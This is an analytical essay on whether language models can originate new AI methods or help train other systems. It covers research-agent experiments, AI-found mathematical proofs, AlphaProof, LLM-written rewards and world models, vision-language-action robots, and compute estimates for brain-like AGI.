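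This process could push LLMs as far as current kinds of improvement allow. Ruthenis imagines a model with a 50% chance of completing, within hours, any familiar type of task that would take a person a thousand years. It might still get 9.9 − 9.11 wrong and be unable to think of anything new. The agents couldn't learn from any score that they are working on the wrong kind of system, so they would keep improving this one.

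Clark agrees that originality is mostly unnecessary for this. In his view, paradigm-shifting ideas like the transformer are rare, and people usually make a working system bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again. He says that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may be able to automate its own development anyway. Clark is far more confident than Ruthenis that this will happen, but his argument gives little reason to expect LLMs to produce anything other than better LLMs.

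Language models would still help people who are looking for new paradigms. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 improve the current kind of model and 200 look for new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, and LLMs can take over a lot of that. Models often fail completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but a researcher with a good idea could use many automated junior researchers to test many versions of it. She would still have to persuade managers to give her computing power, and if she works on robots, she would also need to collect data in the real world.

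Ruthenis likewise expects LLMs to help other approaches even if they are "dead to the world", through programming, literature search and formal mathematics. In mathematics, he suggests that researchers who don't understand a subject could write down a possible formal definition of it and ask an LLM which theorems follow. If the theorems are useless, they try another definition. After enough attempts they might find one that leads to a rich theory, and so to a paradigm for the subject. Ruthenis can name only one important field that needs this, the theory of agents. He also remarks that the mathematics in machine learning papers is often there to impress, which suggests that deep learning has not depended much on theorems so far.

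### What research agents can do now

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

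In the same month, Anthropic published an estimate from its R&D Automation Index that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each piece of it. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of research. Amdahl's law suggests why, since even if that 26% had taken no time, the research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Both companies were measuring work on LLMs, and the inventor Marblestone has in mind would need to do more than an intern who relies on someone else to define the task.

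In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 one of the questions, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, a budget for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

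One question was about personas, the characters that an LLM can take on, and how to control them. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model can handle.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an approach | Planned 42 hours of exploration, settled after 5 | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then tried no new one |
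| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Authors' score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for help with a bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve.

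The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early attempts. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "proof by example".

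Each agent could ask a second copy of the model to review its draft. In fifteen rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again with a new approach, though they had the time and money to do so.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions using their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design. They also had no access to Anthropic's strongest model. A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, although that agent overspent instead of underspending and used the last few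 hundred dollars on writing the paper. Agents did better than in earlier trial runs when they used more reasoning effort, which is somewhat encouraging for people who expect scaling to help.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one at a 2025 workshop and another, which people helped to prepare, at a leading conference on language processing. They consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

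Reviewers can rate a research idea highly as a proposal and change their minds once someone has carried it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 experts ideas that came from either other experts or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea. Reviewers initially preferred the model's ideas. After seeing the results, they lowered their ratings of those ideas significantly more than their ratings of the human ideas, which scored higher on many measures. Current models may well do better, but an impressive list of proposals from one is still weak evidence that any of the proposals work.

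All these questions were easier than inventing a new paradigm. TabPFN is not a language model, so that run gives a little evidence about research outside text, but the agent only had to add a detector to an existing deep learning model.

### Are the mathematical results original?

The best evidence that LLMs can discover things nobody knew comes from mathematics, where progress has been very fast. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could solve problems at about the level of a math contest, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called this view obsolete by May.

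Many of the early successes came from trying a lot of problems. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They obtained 13 solutions and considered one mildly interesting. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models are very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones. He warns of "a big sea of unreported failures" around the successes.

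A later result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that an LLM can use an approach that the experts all overlooked. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Since 1935, everyone working on the subject had translated such problems from analysis into probability, but the model's proof skipped that step. This surprised a mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for years, because the translation had seemed so natural.

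Collas (2026) reports that by August 2026, LLMs were refuting long-standing conjectures and solving old problems for a few thousand dollars each. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker mentions controversy over this announcement but expects AI to change his field irreversibly either way.

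On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts, so it is too early to say how many are important.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new concept. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August essay from Schneier on Security, argued that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Byrnes suggests recognising one by how long other experts need to absorb it. In his view, a great mathematician's truly new work takes them weeks or months, whereas people with the right background understand LLM proofs at once. His test is useful but imperfect, since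 a new idea can be simple enough to understand quickly.

Ruthenis has mostly kept his view. In March 2025, in *A Bear Case*, he predicted that reports of AI innovations would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He also said that his other predictions might fail if LLMs solved mathematics. LLMs have since come much closer to solving mathematics than he expected, but in 2026 he still called all their results "conceptually stale".

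Ruthenis does, however, think LLMs could eventually have made the jump from recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. That jump is only a grade 1 change on the scale from the first section, and Alexander's nine-year median was for a step of exactly this size. So even if Ruthenis is right that LLMs lack deep originality, they might still find the next architecture.

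### Recognising a good method before it works well

A new learning method is harder to judge early than a proof, because it usually starts out worse than the methods it will replace, which people have spent years improving. Transformer recounts that Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, and that hand-coded rules had overtaken this approach by 1971. An automated researcher that ranked methods by their results in 1971 would have chosen the rules. World models are at a similar stage now. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, calls the current general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

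The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment would have been especially bad at this, since they gave up on promising hypotheses after one weak test. But an agent that persisted with everything would waste its budget, so an agent needs some way to tell a wrong idea from an unfinished one. Human researchers often can't tell either, and some of them spend decades on an approach that others have abandoned. When one of them turns out to be right, the field benefits from work that would have scored badly under any sensible rule for choosing what to pursue.

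An LLM could partly make up for poor judgement by proposing many ideas, if testing them were cheap. Suppose people test 100 serious ideas a year and the expected wait for the right one is 15 years, so each idea has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being right. If an LLM's ideas were a hundred times less likely to be right, it would still halve the expected wait by proposing 10,000 a year, provided somebody could recognise the right one. At $2 per chip-hour, testing each of the LLM's ideas for five minutes would cost less than $2,000 a year. If a fair test takes 1,000 chip-hours, the cost rises to $20 million a year. If the right idea needs years of improvement before it beats any existing method, no affordable test will find it.

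AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could provide the reward for reinforcement learning, which would train models to do better research. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected poor papers but were not tested on any good ones, so they may reject everything. Training a reviewer to recognise new paradigms would be even harder, because there are only a few past examples.

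Marblestone's example may be one of the easier cases. LLMs can't keep learning after training, so a new method that did this well would stand out even if it were poor at chatting or programming. Researchers could test it by giving a small system a hundred tasks in a row and measuring how well it learns each new one and remembers the earlier ones. Researchers looking for the algorithm of the cortex still lack a comparable test.

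### What would settle the disagreement

Even a small chance that LLMs could invent a new method brings the expected date somewhat closer. Suppose people alone would need another 15 years on average, and that in five years LLMs become good enough to multiply the arrival rate by ten. The expected wait falls to 5.3 years, which saves 9.7. If there is only a 10% chance of LLMs becoming that good, the expected saving is about one year. The chance would have to be 50% to match the almost five years saved by a speed-up of 1.47 in the earlier example.

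The best evidence for deciding between Marblestone's view and Byrnes's would be a method outside the current paradigm that an LLM originated and people then adopted. The LLM would have to supply the central idea, since Byrnes already expects it to help with the rest. The method would have to change the training objective, the source of data or the learning method itself, because another transformer variant would fit Ruthenis's view as well as Marblestone's. Researchers who had no part in the work would also have to start using the method because of its results, so that impressive announcements that lead nowhere don't count.

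Nothing so far meets all three conditions. The LLM-driven searches in the previous section produced nothing beyond grade 1.

This absence is only modest evidence against Marblestone, because agents have only recently become able to run whole experiments and adoption takes years. It may also be hard to say who had the idea when a researcher and an LLM have discussed a problem for weeks. Laboratories could make this easier by keeping full records of these conversations, including the LLM's proposals that researchers rejected. If one of those proposals later turned out to be right, the record would show that the LLM had the idea and that the researchers failed to recognise it.

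## Language models as components and teachers of other systems

An LLM can help advance a new method without inventing it. It can supply the problems, rewards or simulated worlds that another system learns from, or it can become a permanent part of that system. If the LLM remains part of the system, its weaknesses, such as its frozen parameters, may remain too, whereas a system that only learned from an LLM can outperform it.

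### Translating problems for a theorem prover

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks and a reliable way to score attempts at them. In mathematics, the proof language Lean provides the scoring, but people have written few problems in it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind addressed this shortage when training AlphaProof by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced multiple versions of each, for a total of about 80 million formal problems.

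The translator started from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. To get more training examples, the team had it translate problems with a known correct translation, and a low-powered AlphaProof tried to prove that the two translations were equivalent. AlphaProof, which trained on the translator's output, therefore also helped to train the translator. By the summer of 2024, the translator got 60% of 50 olympiad problems right on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Its mistakes did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

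AlphaProof combines a network of 3 billion parameters with a tree search. Given what remains to be proved, the network proposes next steps, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. Each step loses a point, which favours short proofs. When the search finds a proof or a disproof, the network trains on it. This reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), while the LLM's translation, which it depended on, took about 100,000.

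Hubert and colleagues don't report training AlphaProof without the problems Gemini translated. It would probably have learned much less, because only about 3,500 hand-translated problems would have been left, more than 20,000 times fewer. Once trained, AlphaProof can search for proofs without Gemini. For hard problems, however, DeepMind used Gemini again to write hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before trying again.

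| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam (university) problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Some of the roughly 15 points that the variants seem to add on olympiad problems would have come from more computing alone, because the longest runs used 1,000 times as much as the 12-hour search. The search gained 10.5 points when its computing grew 360-fold. If it had kept gaining at that rate for each tenfold increase, it would have reached about 56% with 500 TPU-days, and the variants would account for only about 2 points. This estimate extrapolates from two measurements, and the variants probably contribute more because searches often have diminishing returns.

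Gemini also guessed answers for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. It made 500 guesses for each of these problems. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem, but only 7% for another. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems that were not about geometry. Hubert and colleagues did not vary the translator's size, so nobody knows whether a larger one would have produced a better prover.

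### When the language model takes over

LLMs have since become very good at proving theorems, the task AlphaProof was built for. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a small prover of the same type as AlphaProof with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a set of olympiad and undergraduate problems. The reported scores for two provers built on LLMs, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, are 88.1% and 99.6%. Nobody has compared small search-based provers with large LLMs at equal computing, so Kripner and Straka don't conclude that AlphaProof's approach is obsolete. They note that the computing budgets reported for several provers built on Qwen leave out the computing used to train Qwen.

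In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, the LLM directs the search for proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches with gaps, an evolutionary search improves the sketches, and Gemini can call AlphaProof to fill a gap. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that this system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

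AlphaProof may not have been essential to these successes. According to the blog post *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), a basic agent with only an LLM and Lean's error messages reproduced all nine solutions. But the full system had already solved those nine problems, so this doesn't show that the basic agent would have done equally well on all 353. Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on Nexus, says the strongest systems for research mathematics, formal or informal, are now typically built around frontier LLMs.

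AlphaProof's history is a reason for caution about treating it as a model for other fields. An LLM helped train this specialist system, but within about two years better LLMs had made it an optional tool. If LLMs never become AGI, there must be some abilities for which they don't make specialist systems optional, but mathematics no longer seems a good place to find those abilities.

### Writing rewards for reinforcement learning

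Most RL tasks have no checker like Lean to score them, so somebody has to write the reward as code, which is easy to get wrong. *Transformer* describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game in which the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

In Nvidia's *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 read a simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote a batch of reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained an agent with each one, and GPT-4 used the results to improve the best one. These rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 dexterous manipulation tasks in another. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and some of these weakly correlated rewards worked much better than the human ones, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing what an expert would have written.

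The trained agent contains no LLM. *MLREF* (2026), a successor that uses the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, separates the search for a reward from the final training. Once the search has produced a final reward, a standard RL algorithm trains new agents from scratch with five different random seeds. These agents don't need an LLM to run, which makes them one of the clearest examples of LLMs helping to build other systems.

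Weaker LLMs can do much of this work. When Eureka's developers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, performance fell but still matched or beat human rewards on most tasks in the easier set. *EvoNav* (2026) compares five LLMs at writing rewards for robot navigation, with everything else held constant:

| Who wrote the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People (the CrowdNav++ baseline) | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.2% |
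| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.2% |

Results differed more between LLMs than between a person and the weakest LLM. The larger Llama failed 9.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the smaller one, which is some evidence that size helps. But the best result came from a model less than a third the size of the larger Llama, and the comparison gives no error margins. With success already at 91%, even a perfect reward writer could add only 9 percentage points on this task.

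A better LLM also doesn't make the agents train faster. Eureka's search takes about 80 training runs per task, judging by the budget *MLREF* gives a rival method to match Eureka's. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) avoids these runs by giving the LLM a causal model of the task. On six new manipulation tasks, the LLM with this model did about as well as methods that improve their rewards over many runs. An LLM with no causal model and only one attempt did worse, especially on long tasks and tasks with fast movement. So a different kind of model can provide part of the improvement that people might expect from a larger LLM.

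In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an LLM rewrites the robot's control program after each trial, replacing RL. This adapts faster and costs less than RL, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale RL. The LLM also becomes the part of the system that learns, so it can't be removed after training the way an LLM used only as a teacher can.

Eureka still needs a person to define success, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls a serious limitation. In the simulated tasks, this definition takes a line or two of code, such as a measure of how far the robot walked. An LLM could also propose rewards for Silver and Sutton's agent or Byrnes's brain-like AGI, but Eureka's method would have no quick score for ranking those rewards.

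### Writing a world model as a program

JEPA learns to predict the world from video, but some environments have rules simple enough to write down. An LLM can read the rules, or a record of what happened, and write a program that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. An ordinary planner then runs the program to try out sequences of actions.

In a puzzle where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, for example, the LLM's first program might treat boxes as walls. When the player pushes a box and it moves, the program's prediction is wrong, so the LLM is shown this example and adds a rule for pushing. A few dozen moves may be enough to learn the rules, whereas an RL agent trained from scratch might need many thousands.

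In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind had Gemini write programs of this kind for ten board and card games. In nearly all of them, a planner that used the programs to search for moves played at least as well as Gemini did choosing moves itself.

The planner usually learns nothing and only calculates from the knowledge in the program. Without the LLM, the program keeps working until the rules change, and then a person has to repair it. A weaker LLM is more likely to get a rule wrong, and the planner will then exploit the mistake, for instance by planning to push a box through a wall. A stronger LLM can handle more complicated rules, but it adds nothing once the program is correct.

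How far this goes depends on how much of the world people or LLMs can describe in code. Nobody has a short program that predicts how a shirt will fold. A warehouse puzzle written in code looks crude, but a box stays where the player left it. Generative world models produce more realistic scenes but are less consistent. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a realistic environment for an AI agent, though Transformer reports that the agent can explore for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs says that such worlds may look perfect from above and "fall apart" when someone tries to drive through them.

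### Giving robots language and general knowledge

Transformer points out that even an LLM that has learned from every book about driving can't drive a car. Developers build vision-language-action models to connect this kind of knowledge to movement. They take a model already trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots, so that it outputs motor commands.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents each robot movement as a short string of numbers in the same format as text, so one network can learn from web pages and robot recordings together. It learns what words mean and what thousands of objects look like from the web pages, and how to move the arm from the recordings. It can then pick up an object that appears in none of the recordings, if it has learned the movement required.

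RT-2's developers also trained the same kind of network without first training it on text and images, and it failed at most tasks with unfamiliar objects or surroundings. Their larger pretrained model generalised better than the smaller one. So scaling helps this kind of robot, but the text-trained part remains in the finished system and makes up most of the network that moves the arm.

V-JEPA 2 works without an LLM but needs a picture of the goal. This makes it hard to give it an instruction such as "put the medicine where the children can't reach it", which doesn't correspond to any one picture. JEPA hybrids that include a language model can take such instructions. If the LLM does nothing else, it is an interface that developers could later replace without redesigning the world model.

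Neither approach removes the shortage of data about physical actions. The internet contains far less footage of people doing everyday tasks than text, so start-ups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. People still have to record this footage, though a larger LLM might help to label it.

### Would imitating people help a new method?

These systems learn from LLMs or contain them. A new method could also learn directly from the human writing that LLMs learn from. Byrnes disagreed about this, in the comments on his *Foom & Doom 1*, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic who thought brain-like AGI would need years of engineering.

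Greenblatt argues that nearly every paradigm lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. They could train an early, inefficient version of a brain-like algorithm on the best human data, using as much computing as a large LLM. It would then become useful earlier, while still well below the level of the finished method. They might also combine it with an LLM.

Byrnes replied that people don't learn this way. An LLM that often sees a statement in a certain context during training will start to produce that statement itself, but when Alice hears Bob make the same statement, she may think he is talking nonsense. Byrnes expects that a module that forced Alice to repeat what Bob says would hinder her learning. He thinks predicting what Bob would say clearly helps Alice, but he objects to turning that prediction directly into her own behaviour.

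Greenblatt answered that people do learn by imitation, and that it doesn't matter whether one calls it prediction as long as human data helps. He thought the question was whether engineers could use the data somehow, even if the brain's algorithm wouldn't use it that way.

Greenblatt and Byrnes both appeal to Go. Greenblatt says that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that human games and rules of thumb were enough to make quite strong ones. Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. This is an odd choice for his side, because AlphaGo itself was first trained to imitate human moves.

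AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started from random moves and overtook that version within three days of training. But it also had a better network and a simpler search, so its success doesn't show that learning from human games had limited AlphaGo. AlphaZero then applied the same approach of learning without human games to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

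AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike Zero, it began with human games and used some hand-designed features. Around New Year 2017, it won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11.

The history of Go partly supports both views. Imitation produced a program that could beat top human players a year and a half before DeepMind published one that didn't use imitation, which is the kind of head start Greenblatt has in mind. The best program used no human games, which fits Byrnes's view, though Master's hand-designed features might explain why it lost to that program. Even if imitation did hinder Master, it still played better than humans.

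Learning from scratch is also unusually easy in Go. A program that plays random legal moves against itself wins half its games, so it has successes to learn from at the start. In Lean, a random string of characters almost never makes a valid step, let alone a proof. Kripner and Straka consider supervised training on human-written material necessary for this reason, and they keep mixing some of it in later to stabilise the learning. Hubert and colleagues likewise took 10% of AlphaProof's training examples from human proofs throughout its reinforcement learning. AlphaProof still improved far beyond its starting level, so the human proofs plainly didn't prevent improvement, though they could have slowed it a little, since Hubert and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning without them.

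A kitchen robot seems closer to Lean than to Go, because it can carry out almost any random movement, but very few sequences of random movements will make a cup of tea. The head start Greenblatt describes therefore looks more valuable for open-ended tasks than the history of Go suggests, and Silver's plan to use no pre-training looks harder.

Byrnes can also reply that he expects a method that includes imitation to be no better than LLMs, and that his claim about rapid progress only concerns systems that do impressive things LLMs can't. A hybrid that used imitation would therefore count against him if it clearly surpassed LLMs, but not if it merely matched them.

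Even if Greenblatt is right, further scaling of LLMs would deserve only part of the credit, because people wrote the text and it would exist even if nobody trained a larger model. Better LLMs could still clean it up, translate it or add to it, as Gemini did for AlphaProof.

### Which of these systems count

The first section proposed testing a hybrid by imagining it without its text-trained part. It helps to apply this test to the finished system, because an LLM used only in training is not part of that system.

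| System | Text-trained part of the finished system | Non-LLM method? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with a Eureka-style reward | None | Yes |
| Planner with an LLM-written program | None, but the program contains what the LLM knew | Probably |
| AlphaProof, search alone | The prover, whose training began with text | Depends on the weight given to RL |
| RT-2 | Most of the network | No |
| AlphaProof Nexus | The LLM that directs the work | No |

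AlphaProof depends on text more than its reputation suggests. Before any reinforcement learning (RL), its 3-billion-parameter network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, and then about 300,000 steps from human proofs. Even without Gemini, it is a small language model that has had a great deal of RL. It counts as an LLM if systems are classified by how they started, but it can reasonably be called a non-LLM method if the test is where most of its skill at proving came from.

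If we count only the first two rows of the table, LLMs have certainly helped to build other systems, but mostly by doing jobs that people could also do. If writing the reward by hand takes 20% of an RL project, and today's LLMs already halve that time, then LLMs can speed up the project by at most another factor of 1.13, the same limit as for coding. The gain could be larger if LLMs found rewards that people would never think of, and Eureka gives a little evidence that they sometimes do.

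If RT-2 and AlphaProof Nexus also count, the benefit from better LLMs looks much bigger. But in those systems the LLM does much of the reasoning, so if LLMs lack something that AGI needs, the rest of the system would have to supply it. A robot arm or a proof checker is unlikely to do that, but a world model that learns for itself might, so the JEPA hybrids deserve the most attention. Developers could test how much these hybrids depend on language by swapping in a smaller LLM and measuring whether the robot gets worse at moving things or only at following instructions.

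## Chips, data centres and training software

In the Astral Codex Ten post discussed earlier, Alexander expects a new method to skip the scaling that took up most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, because the computing power already exists.

The history only partly supports this. OpenAI had GPT-3 by mid-2020, almost two and a half years before ChatGPT. It scaled further during that time, but it also learned to train the model on people's ratings, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark. A new method may need a similar step between its first large model and its first useful one, even if the data centres already exist.

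A new method would also benefit from only part of the progress LLMs have made since GPT-3. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of a 2020 AGI forecast, Alexander gives newer figures from the research group Epoch AI. Each year, the computing available for training grows 3.6-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computing about 3 times as effective. If both rates held for the six years since GPT-3, actual computing grew about 2,200-fold and effective computing about 1.5 million-fold. A laboratory could use the 2,200-fold increase for a new method straight away. The remaining factor of about 700 comes from algorithms developed for LLMs, and much of it may not carry over. Byrnes doubts that his brain-like method would need it. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that this kind of progress depends on LLMs' reliance on data and computing.

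Even with the chips in place, scaling takes time. A team that starts with a training run of 10²¹ FLOP and makes each run ten times larger than the last, fixing whatever breaks, needs five steps to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At four months per step, that takes 20 months, which is still much faster than waiting for new data centres.

### The price of a lifetime of learning

In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 3×10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much computing cost roughly $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 in five years. $1 billion buys 5,000 such runs at the first price and about 33,000 at the second. If AGI needs about as much computing as a person's learning does, researchers can now afford many attempts. The commenter still gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress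 on LLMs stalled.

The lifetime figure is very uncertain. The first 32 years of life last about a billion seconds, so 3×10²³ FLOP corresponds to a brain that performs 3×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes on a pulse between once a second and once every ten seconds. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, but gave a probability of up to 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

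Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like system, and warned that creating or training one is a substantial further challenge. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Alexander reviews, also tried to estimate the computation needed for training. According to Epoch AI's guide to her forecast, she put a lifetime of learning at about 10²⁷ FLOP and raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure implies 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, so it probably already includes some allowance for inefficiency.

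| Estimate | Training computing (FLOP) | Cost at the commenter's 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4's | 2×10²² | $13,000 |
| The commenter | 3×10²³ | $200,000 |
| Carlsmith's range for a billion seconds | 10²² to 10²⁶ | $7,000 to $67 million |
| Cotra's median for a lifetime | 10²⁸ | $6.7 billion |

Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% in her forecast, partly because it implied a substantial chance that transformative AI would need only about as much computing as DeepMind used for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. LLMs have strengthened this objection. GPT-4's training used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times the commenter's estimate for a lifetime, without producing AGI. A lifetime's worth of computing is therefore not enough without the right algorithm, and we can't know how much computing that algorithm would need until someone finds it.

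Whether further scaling would matter depends on which estimate is right. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and today's largest runs use about 2,200 times as much, or around 2×10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's median estimate is about 50 times higher still, a level the largest runs would reach after three more years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. If she is right, stopping now could put the necessary training run out of reach for years, but existing data centres are already big enough if any of the lower estimates is right.

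Current rents suggest that the commenter's price was somewhat low. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 3×10²³ FLOP would take 83,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. At these two prices, the run would cost $228,000 to $294,000 if the chips never had to wait for data or for each other. At 40% of top speed, a more realistic average for a large run, it would cost $570,000 to $735,000, and $1 billion would buy about 1,400 to 1,750 runs instead of 5,000.

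The commenter may have assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. But to fall from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years, the price would have to drop by almost a third every year, and rents have risen this year.

### Would one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes explains why he expects brain-like AGI to need so little computing in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses the lower estimate of the number of synapses, which gives at most 10¹⁴ pulses through synapses per second, and allows one FLOP per pulse. He then guesses that running the brain's algorithm directly would take perhaps a hundredth of the computing needed to simulate the neurons. Similarly, he notes, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly but would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.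 He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, performs 8.3×10¹³ FLOP per second.

The card also has to hold what the AGI knows. Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in an LLM, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after someone reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, and it could read 100 gigabytes at most ten times a second.

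Byrnes nevertheless remained 75% confident that a gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He believes most memories are inactive at any given moment, so the program would not have to read everything for each thought. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks training would take about 1,000 such chips because of their limited memory.

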